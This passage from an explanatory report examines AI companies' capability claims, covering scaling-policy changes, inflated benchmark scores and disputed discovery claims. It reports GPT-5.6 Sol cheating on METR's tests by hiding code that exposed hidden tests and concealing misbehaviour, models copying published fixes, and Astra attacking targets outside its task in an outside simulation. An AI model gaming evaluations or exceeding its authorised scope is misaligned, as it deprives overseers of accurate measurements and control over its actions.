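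Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days in the same post. If a new model would otherwise arrive every eight weeks, a two-week wait lengthens the cycle to ten weeks and slows the pace of releases by at most a fifth. The actual slowdown is smaller, because researchers can use the previous model in the meantime. The six-week delay is the more expensive of the two measures, since Anthropic pays for its computing capacity whether or not it is training a model.

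### Promises to pause

Crossing one of Anthropic's capability thresholds once had much heavier consequences for the company. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) restated a 2023 commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. The rewrite of 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund call this the most significant change to the policy so far.

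Anthropic argued that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if a careful company stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. It kept two narrower commitments to delay its work. The first applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. It lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if every rival that has or will soon have such a model can show strong safeguards and Anthropic has not matched them.

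Neither commitment is likely to bind soon. Several companies are close together at the frontier, so clear evidence of a single leader will be rare, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether there is one. Anthropic can still pause in other circumstances and writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so. Amodei wrote in November that he thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

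In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that people, possibly including employees who chose Anthropic over a rival, had relied on the old promises when they made important decisions. He expects the new policy to have some influence on the company but says its basic principle is flexibility. The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* defends the change from the inside. Its author worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, and one aim was to make companies hurry. If a model would be unsafe under a company's rules without certain safeguards, its staff have to build them in time. Anthropic now hopes to get the same effect by publishing a list of safety goals and grading itself on them.

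The softer policy may also encourage honesty. A rule that forces a company to stop work gives it a strong reason to conclude that it has not crossed the threshold. If crossing brings only extra monitoring and an outside review, the company loses less by admitting it. The evidence since February is mixed. Anthropic let METR publish its disagreement and told investors that the threshold was close, but the public version of the August report left out the doubt expressed in the private version. The softer policy also protects the public less, because it doesn't require a company that crosses the threshold to stop work.

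OpenAI and Google had already made their safeguards depend partly on what other companies did. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any change, to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to remain more protective than the other developer. Google wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

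OpenAI also set its top threshold for self-improvement much higher than Anthropic's. Under the 2025 version of its safety rules, a model counted as Critical if it produced a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and kept that up for several months. An acceleration of the size METR found at Anthropic would fall far short of that, so the same research speed could require Anthropic to act but not OpenAI. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face.

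## Benchmark scores and what outside tests found

Benchmark scores are the easiest capability claims for outsiders to check, because anyone with the model and the questions can rerun the test. Outside testers often get a different score, usually because of choices the company made about how to run the test. Most of those choices are reasonable individually.

### How a company produces a score

A company first decides which version of the model to test. Developers usually finish training with several candidates, each slightly better at different things, and the one that scores best may not be the one customers get. The company then decides how much computing power the model may use on each question, which harness to run it in, which questions to use and how many attempts to allow. Software, people or another AI model then marks the answers.

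A model's score can depend heavily on how much reasoning it is set to do. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, a foundation that designs puzzle tests for AI, gives the model's results at six levels of reasoning effort in the same harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that come without instructions. Astra scored 17.5 per cent at the low setting, 38.6 per cent at medium and 62.7 per cent at the maximum. With reasoning switched off it scored 35.2 per cent, twice its score at the low setting, so more reasoning does not always help. A company that publishes only the score from its best setting tells customers little about the cheaper ones.

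Extra attempts can matter as much. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 40 per cent of the time. If the company counts a problem as solved when any one of four attempts succeeds, the expected score is

1 − 0.6⁴ = 87 per cent.

The higher figure is fair if the user can easily tell which of the four answers is right, as a programmer sometimes can by running the code, but misleading if the user would have to guess.

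Many benchmarks have a public set of questions, which may have ended up in a model's training data, and a private or "semi-private" set that few people have seen. On 24 November 2025 Anthropic revised a chart in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, replacing scores on the public questions of ARC-AGI-1, an older ARC Prize test, with scores on the semi-private ones. It also corrected its statement that it had trained the model only on the public training questions, when it had used a reshuffled mix of the public training and test questions. It had not trained on the semi-private set, so the corrected chart was sound, but readers of the first version could not have known how much of the public scores came from training on those questions.

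A launch post also shows rivals' scores, which the company must either measure itself or take from elsewhere. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers reran the competing models under the same conditions as their own in only 8 of the reports, while 22 reports took some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. A copied score may reflect a different harness or number of attempts, and a reader cannot tell how much of a model's lead comes from such differences. Only 8 of the 40 reports included any third-party test.

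### The best of 27 versions

In early 2025, the ranking that AI companies most wanted to lead was Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena. Visitors to the site ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses a statistical method to turn millions of votes into scores. A model with a 20-point lead over another wins about 53 per cent of their contests.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let a few companies enter many private versions of a model and publish only the result they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4's release in April 2025. Google had 10 in the first three months of that year, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories.

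The option to choose raises a score even if all the versions are equally good. Every score has some random error, because it depends on which visitors happened to vote and on what they asked. Suppose that each of 27 versions truly deserves 1,200 points and that the error has a standard deviation, the usual measure of scatter, of 10 points. The chance that any one version scores less than 1.96 standard deviations above its true level is 97.5 per cent. The chance that all 27 do is

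0.975²⁷ = 50 per cent.

There is therefore an even chance that at least one version will score 1.96 standard deviations or more above its true level. On average, the best of the 27 will score about 2.0 standard deviations above its true level, at 1,220 points. A rival that entered one equally good model would score 1,200 on average.

The 10-point error in this example is realistic. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. Four other models ranked between the two copies.

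Real candidates differ in quality, so the top scorer's lead is partly real. If the true quality of the versions also varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 will lead the average version by about 28 points. Roughly half of that lead is real, and the other half would disappear in a second test. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect with much larger variation, but their paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Choosing the best version certainly inflates its score, but the size of the effect on the real leaderboard is uncertain.

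Companies also collect visitors' questions through each private version and can use them for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70 per cent, and its win rate on a test drawn from Arena questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The same data helped little on other tasks. The version of Llama 4 that Meta put on the leaderboard was tuned for conversation and differed from the one people could download.

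Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the same leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models less often than rival models. They disclosed this, and anyone can check the arithmetic of how selection affects scores. Their main proposal was that the site permanently publish the score of every version a company submits.

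### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024 with the help of more than 60 mathematicians. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had solved 25.2 per cent of them. OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became public the same day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI later acknowledged that it should have been more open about the relationship.

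Epoch AI published its own test of o3 on 18 April 2025, in which the model scored about 10 per cent (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI's score might have been higher because OpenAI used a more powerful internal harness, allowed more computing, or tested on a different set of problems (180, compared with Epoch AI's 290). Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* notes that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's.

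The choice of problems probably explains only part of the gap. A score of 25.2 per cent on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the 290 problems included all 180 of the earlier ones, those 45 answers would give a score of 15.5 per cent even if o3 had failed every added problem. In that case, the rest of the gap must come from the harness, the computing power or the version of the model. OpenAI's figure was real, but the score in the headlines came from its most favourable conditions, and four months passed before anyone outside the company could show how well the version sold to customers would score.

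OpenAI still has exclusive access to some FrontierMath problems, according to the note on Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). With that access, it could train on those problems or pick settings that suit them. There is no evidence that OpenAI did either for o3, and Epoch AI published a score for the model less than half the one OpenAI reported, despite the company's funding.

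### GPT-6 Astra's launch claims

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra had reached the top of two benchmarks, with 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Epoch AI's figure for the FrontierMath tier was 97.6 per cent, which rounds to OpenAI's. ARC Prize, an outside foundation, ran the ARC-AGI-3 test and obtained two results. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post, gave the higher one.

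The 62.7 per cent result comes from what ARC Prize calls its Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The 99.9 per cent result comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features designed by OpenAI that keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise a session when it outgrows the model's memory. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7 per cent in this harness.

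Five weeks before the launch, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued for these features. It explained that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game afresh at every step. When OpenAI switched on the two features, which it uses in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text.

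Their argument is a good one for customers, who will use Astra with those features switched on, but it is weaker as a basis for comparing companies. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every model the same conditions, and because ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should manage without special help. It now publishes both results with labels.

The figures that spread after the launch were 99.9 per cent for Astra and 7.8 per cent for Sol, a thirteenfold gain, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. In the Standard harness, Astra's score was eight times Sol's, still a very large improvement in one generation. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet had itself published the mismatched comparison.

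A better harness may raise other models' scores just as much. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16 per cent on ARC Prize's leaderboard, reached 99.95 per cent with the company's open-source toolkit. The developers tested their own product, so the claim needs checking. If it holds, a score near 100 per cent is weak evidence of how Astra compares with its rivals.

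The ARC-AGI-3 score is also easy to misread. It depends on how many moves the model takes as well as whether it finishes, and OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games, although people can solve them all. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike the real world.

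OpenAI also claimed that Astra led in professional work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of AI models, found mixed results. Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at the top of the company's overall index, at about 40 per cent of the cost per task, and led on tests of business workflows and of reasoning over long documents. But on a benchmark that Artificial Analysis had adapted from OpenAI's own collection of professional tasks, Astra scored about 45 points below the older Sol (on a scale like Chatbot Arena's). Astra took 24 steps per task there, compared with 45 for Sol, so it may have stopped too early. It also scored 68 per cent on a programming test, where Sol had scored 72.

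One safety result in OpenAI's launch post is the opposite of what an outside test found. OpenAI tested whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when its task was difficult or impossible. It reported that Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48 per cent of the time and that Astra never did. In the simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute described earlier, Astra attacked targets outside its task far more often than Sol. The two tests set different tasks, so both results can be accurate, but a buyer who saw only OpenAI's would have concluded that Astra no longer went beyond its authorised targets.

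### Coding tests with faulty marking

Some benchmarks give misleading scores no matter how carefully a company runs them. SWE-bench takes real problem reports from open-source software projects and asks a model to write the fix. Tests the model cannot see then check whether the program works. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers remove bad tasks and published the remaining 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard entry in launch posts.

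OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 runs. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.

About 82 of the benchmark's problems, or 16 per cent, are faulty. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84 per cent. The best published score had already reached 80.9 per cent, so faulty problems accounted for most of the remaining gap to 100, and a lead of a few points near the top meant little.

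The audit also found that models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reproduced the original fix for one problem when given a hint, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment from another problem. Google's Gemini 3 Flash also recalled details of a fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the description. These make up 6 per cent of the benchmark, a rough estimate of how much memory may have added to the score.

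OpenAI recommended that developers use a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. By July 2026 it had withdrawn that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review confirmed by a researcher found faults in 27.4 per cent, and a panel of engineers found them in 34.1 per cent. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong by an outsider who checked the whole set, reports that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks were unsolvable.

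The estimates are closer than they look, because some of OpenAI's broken tasks have tests that are too easy, which raises scores. Without those, the review and the panel leave 23 and 25 per cent of tasks with tests that are too strict or descriptions that are vague or misleading, close to the top of the outsider's range. This agreement matters because OpenAI has a commercial interest in which tests people use. If these figures are right, a model working only from the descriptions could score at most about 75 to 77 per cent. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, which is above that limit.

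Some models had probably looked up the answers. Hyrax (2026) describes a study by Cursor, which sells a code editor and its own AI models. Cursor found that in 63 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's successful attempts, the model had retrieved the published fix from the project's history or the web. When Cursor blocked access to both, the score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. The score would have fallen much further if the model had needed every fix it retrieved, so it could apparently have solved about three-quarters of the tasks where it retrieved a fix without doing so. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding models that copied solutions.

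An outside test can confirm a company's score without confirming the ability it is meant to measure. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, reproduced OpenAI's reported SWE-Bench Pro scores for GPT-5.4 in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI had reported its result honestly, but nearly a third of the test's tasks were faulty.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR met a related problem in June 2026 when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task at which the model would succeed half the time. METR estimates this from more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated, by exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods to raise its score, more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task Sol hid code in its draft answers that revealed the hidden tests, and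 in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's normal rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As if they had not happened | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The results differ so much because the estimate depends largely on the longest tasks, and there are few of them. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of these tasks. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, which shows how loosely the remaining tasks constrained the estimate.

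The lowest figure, 11.3 hours, is the most useful for an employer, who wants the work done within the rules. It is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It may understate what Sol can do, because the model might have completed some of the tasks honestly if it had not cheated. METR treated none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, partly from benchmark scores that OpenAI itself had supplied.

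### Terminal-Bench and the size of the gap

Terminal-Bench allows the most direct comparisons because several organisations have run it on the same models. It tests AI systems on command-line tasks, such as configuring software or training a small model. OpenAI has reported scores from its own programming agent, Codex, while Anthropic, Google and outside testers have often used Terminus 2, a common harness.

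The choice of harness can change how models rank. The official Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4 per cent in Codex and Claude Fable 5 at 83.1 per cent in Claude Code. When both models run in Terminus 2, Fable 5 leads by 80.4 to 78.2. The margins of error are about 2 points either way, so neither lead is secure, but a company could still advertise first place by choosing the harness that favours its model.

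OpenAI published a score of 82.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the older version of the benchmark, according to AI Insight Log's *GPT-5.5 Launches Overnight, Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Key Programming Benchmarks*. The same launch table gave Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 69.4, presumably Anthropic's own figure. The testing company Vals AI ran both models in Terminus 2, and its *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) lists 73.2 for GPT-5.5 and 68.5 for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 still led in the outside test, but by 4.7 points instead of 13.3.

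Anthropic and OpenAI also tested some of the same models. A comparison page, *Opus 4.6 vs GPT Codex 5.3 vs GPT 5.4*, lists GPT-5.2-Codex at 64.0 per cent in OpenAI's tests and 64.7 in Anthropic's, although OpenAI used the Codex harness and Anthropic used Terminus 2. The gap is larger for Claude Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) gives it 82.7 per cent in Anthropic's tests, which used a harness called mini-SWE-agent, and 78.9 in OpenAI's table. OpenAI's figure matches the official leaderboard, so OpenAI had not lowered its rival's score. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported 88.8 per cent, and Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) gives 85.8.

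| Benchmark | Model | Developer's figure | Outside figure | Source of the outside figure | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | o3 | 25.2% | About 10% | Epoch AI | About +15 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-5.5 | 82.7% | 73.2% | Vals AI | +9.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.7% | 78.9% | Terminal-Bench | +3.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 85.8% | Vals AI | +3.0 |
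| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.4% | 68.5% | Vals AI | +0.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.0% | 64.7% | Anthropic | −0.7 |

In four of the five Terminal-Bench cases, the developer's score is higher than the outside one. The average gap across all five is 3.3 points, or 1.8 without GPT-5.5. These cases were simply the ones available, so they can't represent the industry, and most of the gap may come from the harness. Still, they suggest that companies' scores on this test run slightly high and that large gaps are unusual. A lead of 2 or 3 points in a launch post is therefore doubtful, while a lead of 20 is more reliable.

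Small leads mean even less on newer versions of the test. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, so each is worth 1.5 points. In September Artificial Analysis scored Astra at 59 per cent in its main index and 56 per cent in Codex, so on this test OpenAI's own harness gave the lower result. Fable 5.1 scored 52 per cent in the main index. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* ranked the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2 per cent, two tasks ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, which was third with 64.1. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was second with 65.2.

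### How independent the testers are

An outside tester needs money, access to the model and permission to publish, and AI companies can influence all three. METR accepts no payment for evaluations, but it tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave it both the final model and a version without the usual safeguards, along with the model's unedited reasoning. In return, METR could publish its post only after OpenAI's communications and legal staff had reviewed and approved it. METR had worked under the same terms when it tested an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

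METR said that it changed none of its conclusions, and that it had an informal understanding that the review was only meant to check for confidential material. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR asked readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR did criticise Sol in the published text for cheating and concealing misbehaviour, which is some evidence that OpenAI did not use its power to soften the result, but readers would not learn of a case in which a company did.

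Testers who wait for the public release don't need anyone's approval, but their results come late. Epoch AI's test of o3 appeared four months after the claim. ARC Prize must have had access to Astra before the launch, because OpenAI's launch post quoted the foundation's Greg Kamradt calling it "the best model we've ever tested". The Chinese edition of the post also includes praise from Epoch AI's Greg Burnham. An organisation that wants early access to the next model has a reason to praise the current one. ARC Prize nevertheless published the 62.7 per cent score beside the 99.9 per cent score and stated that both came from the same model.

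AI companies gain nothing by overstating a rival's results, so their agreement with a rival's published score is especially informative. Anthropic's score for GPT-5.2-Codex was 0.7 points higher than the one OpenAI had published.

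## Claims of scientific discovery and what specialists found

No answer key exists for a new scientific discovery, so specialists have to check a company's claim by reading the work, searching earlier publications for the same result or, in biology, repeating the experiments. This can take months, and the press usually reports the claim before they finish.

Mathematicians can also check a proof faster by writing it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every logical step. A Lean check shows that a proof is correct but not that it is new. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tries to close that gap with software. A literature search can show that a result is old, but it cannot prove that one is new, because the searcher may have missed a paper.

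Readers can judge a claim of scientific discovery by asking whether the result is true, whether it is new, how much of the work the AI did, and whether the company corrected any mistakes. A company can be right on some of these points and wrong on others.

### The Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers with solutions he had missed.

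OpenAI's staff deleted most of the posts and admitted the mistake. A month later, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) accurately described the work as finding published solutions to 10 problems and published partial progress on 10 more. These searches were useful because mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that others had already solved.

AI systems began to solve open Erdős problems in January 2026, though mostly easy ones. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that one supposed success, problem 397, turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese contest. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a forum member known for finding older solutions searched for one to problem 728 and found none. However, the problem was minor and was solved with known methods.

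*From Solvers to Research* (2026) counted entries in a community register, using data up to June. By the lower of its two counts, AI worked with little human help in 118 cases, and comparable published work existed for 61 of them, or about half.

The later results were much stronger. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. In August it published ten more results, including solutions to Erdős problems 146 and 183, each with a Lean proof. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model produced the arguments, and people helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean versions. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems the model failed to solve.

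Bloom, who had corrected the 2025 claim, was impressed this time. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) calls the solutions to the unit-distance problem and problems 146 and 183 "a watershed moment", because many mathematicians had published papers on these problems without solving them. Bloom had already co-written one of the five papers that OpenAI lists as building on the unit-distance result.

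### Anthropic's enzyme system

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system. About 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 to examine further, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent found short repeating pieces of DNA next to two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

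Other researchers had already identified the enzyme, which copies RNA into DNA. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic thought Claude was the first to recognise that the repeats and a second protein were parts of one system. Nobody knows what the system does. Anthropic published the work as a preprint, without peer review. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing", though Anthropic itself released his remarks. On the day of the announcement, Amodei told the UN Security Council that the finding was preliminary but might prove to be a new way of editing genes.

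Within days, Mestre, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the claim that Claude had found the system independently. He said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work, according to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times.

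If Mestre is right, Claude was not the first to find the system. It is harder to tell whether his team's conversations helped Claude. The agents could have found the repeats from the DNA data alone, and Amodei said that a team at Stanford University had independently described a similar but distinct system. Similar finds by several groups make it more believable that Claude worked independently, but they also make its achievement less remarkable. Only Anthropic has the training data and agent records that could show whether the conversations played a part.

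*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), an announcement Anthropic last modified on 7 October, still says that Claude worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. Under its rules, a blowup counts even if an outside force acts on the fluid.

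On 8 September 2026 OpenAI said that an unreleased model had found such a blowup. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that OpenAI told reporters on a call before outsiders could see the proof. OpenAI soon published a 166-page paper and a Lean version that anyone can check.

Specialists have found no serious error. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but could learn little from it. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University then rewrote the argument so that people could follow it. Their *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) called the work "a major advance", and they completed their account in November with *Part II* (2026). They claim no original contribution, but two outside specialists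 working through the whole construction is much better evidence that the proof is correct than a company's announcement. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) already builds on OpenAI's theorem.

OpenAI answered the Clay Institute's question, but not the one most specialists care about, which concerns a fluid with no outside force. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that three mathematicians soon proved OpenAI's method cannot work without a contrived force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told him that the Clay problem was settled but "the main problem for the Navier-Stokes equations is not".

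The general approach was not new either. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years working out how to build a force that causes a blowup. On 7 September Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used that research programme, with help from AI, to produce a blowup in a fluid without friction.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the division of work in unusual detail. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and reached the result 88 hours after the first agents started. That would be about a century of continuous work if every agent had run for the full 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours on the Lean version.

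People chose the problem, gave different versions of it to different groups of agents, moved agents from other problems, and passed the best ideas between groups. They started after hearing a rumour that two Clay problems had been solved. Such a rumour suggests that an expensive search may succeed, even though it contains no mathematics.

Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Buckmaster said he and Alpöge had put all their drafts into OpenAI's Codex, and that he got no answer when he asked a second time about training. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, but it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data derived from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raised the wider question of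 whether scientists can safely use these tools on unpublished work. AI companies could lose customers over the dispute, because they sell tools to researchers and also compete with them for discoveries.

OpenAI acknowledged the pair's priority on the frictionless case and said it would not claim the prize. It also stated in its post that a force is applied to the fluid, so there was little to correct. The company presented the result as evidence of the pace of AI progress and said it might need to make "more deliberate choices" about that pace, so the post was both a capability claim and a mild warning.

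### The 722 manuscripts

In September OpenAI also said its model had resolved more than 100 open problems, without naming them. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, some on famous problems. A day later it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI said its own audit had found the flaws, whereas Scientific American credited outside experts with spotting the sign error.

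The withdrawals are a poor guide to the error rate, because almost nobody had read the manuscripts by then. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof by late November. If that share also holds for the 372 groups, more than 200 of them still lack a computer-checked proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some to contain possibly serious errors.

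Experts disagreed about the quality of the manuscripts. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era, while Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of them as AI-generated junk. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), by the mathematician Melissa Lee, reports that a senior colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

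The best-known claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in computer science, and progress towards the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had not confirmed either by October, when International Business Times published *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. An independent advisory group that OpenAI had consulted did not endorse the results.

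This time OpenAI said how many problems it had tried, about 4,000. If each group of results answers one of them, the model succeeded about 9 per cent of the time, before subtracting errors. But OpenAI published only results that it considered significant, so the model may have solved more. Some mathematicians also suspect that the model posed many of the questions itself, because they are very specific. The prompts would help to settle this, but OpenAI did not publish them.

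### A controlled test

Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to avoid these uncertainties. Bloom picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered difficult and interesting. Each AI system got one attempt at each conjecture, with no human help and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The system had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, and a separate program checked that it had not altered the statement.

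A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the open problems, or 3 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra had solved nearly all the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, which have known answers, so its low score here shows how much harder open problems are.

Adamczewski and Bloom also gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and the number of problems it solved rose to five. One of the additional solutions disproved Erdős problem 1, which dates from 1931. All the attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, compared with about $10,000 in the controlled run. Astra solved two of the five every time it tried. It made 172 attempts on 56 other problems and solved none, so repeated attempts may help on a few problems but not on most.

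The 3 per cent is probably too low as a measure of Astra's mathematical ability. Astra may have found arguments that it could not write in Lean, and Bloom chose only from problems that earlier AI systems had not solved. Company announcements have the opposite bias because they mostly include problems the model solved.

### Which discoveries have held up

| Claim | Is it true? | Is it new? | What did the AI do? | Did the company correct it? |
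|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Erdős problems (OpenAI staff, October 2025) | Solutions existed | No | Found published papers | Yes |
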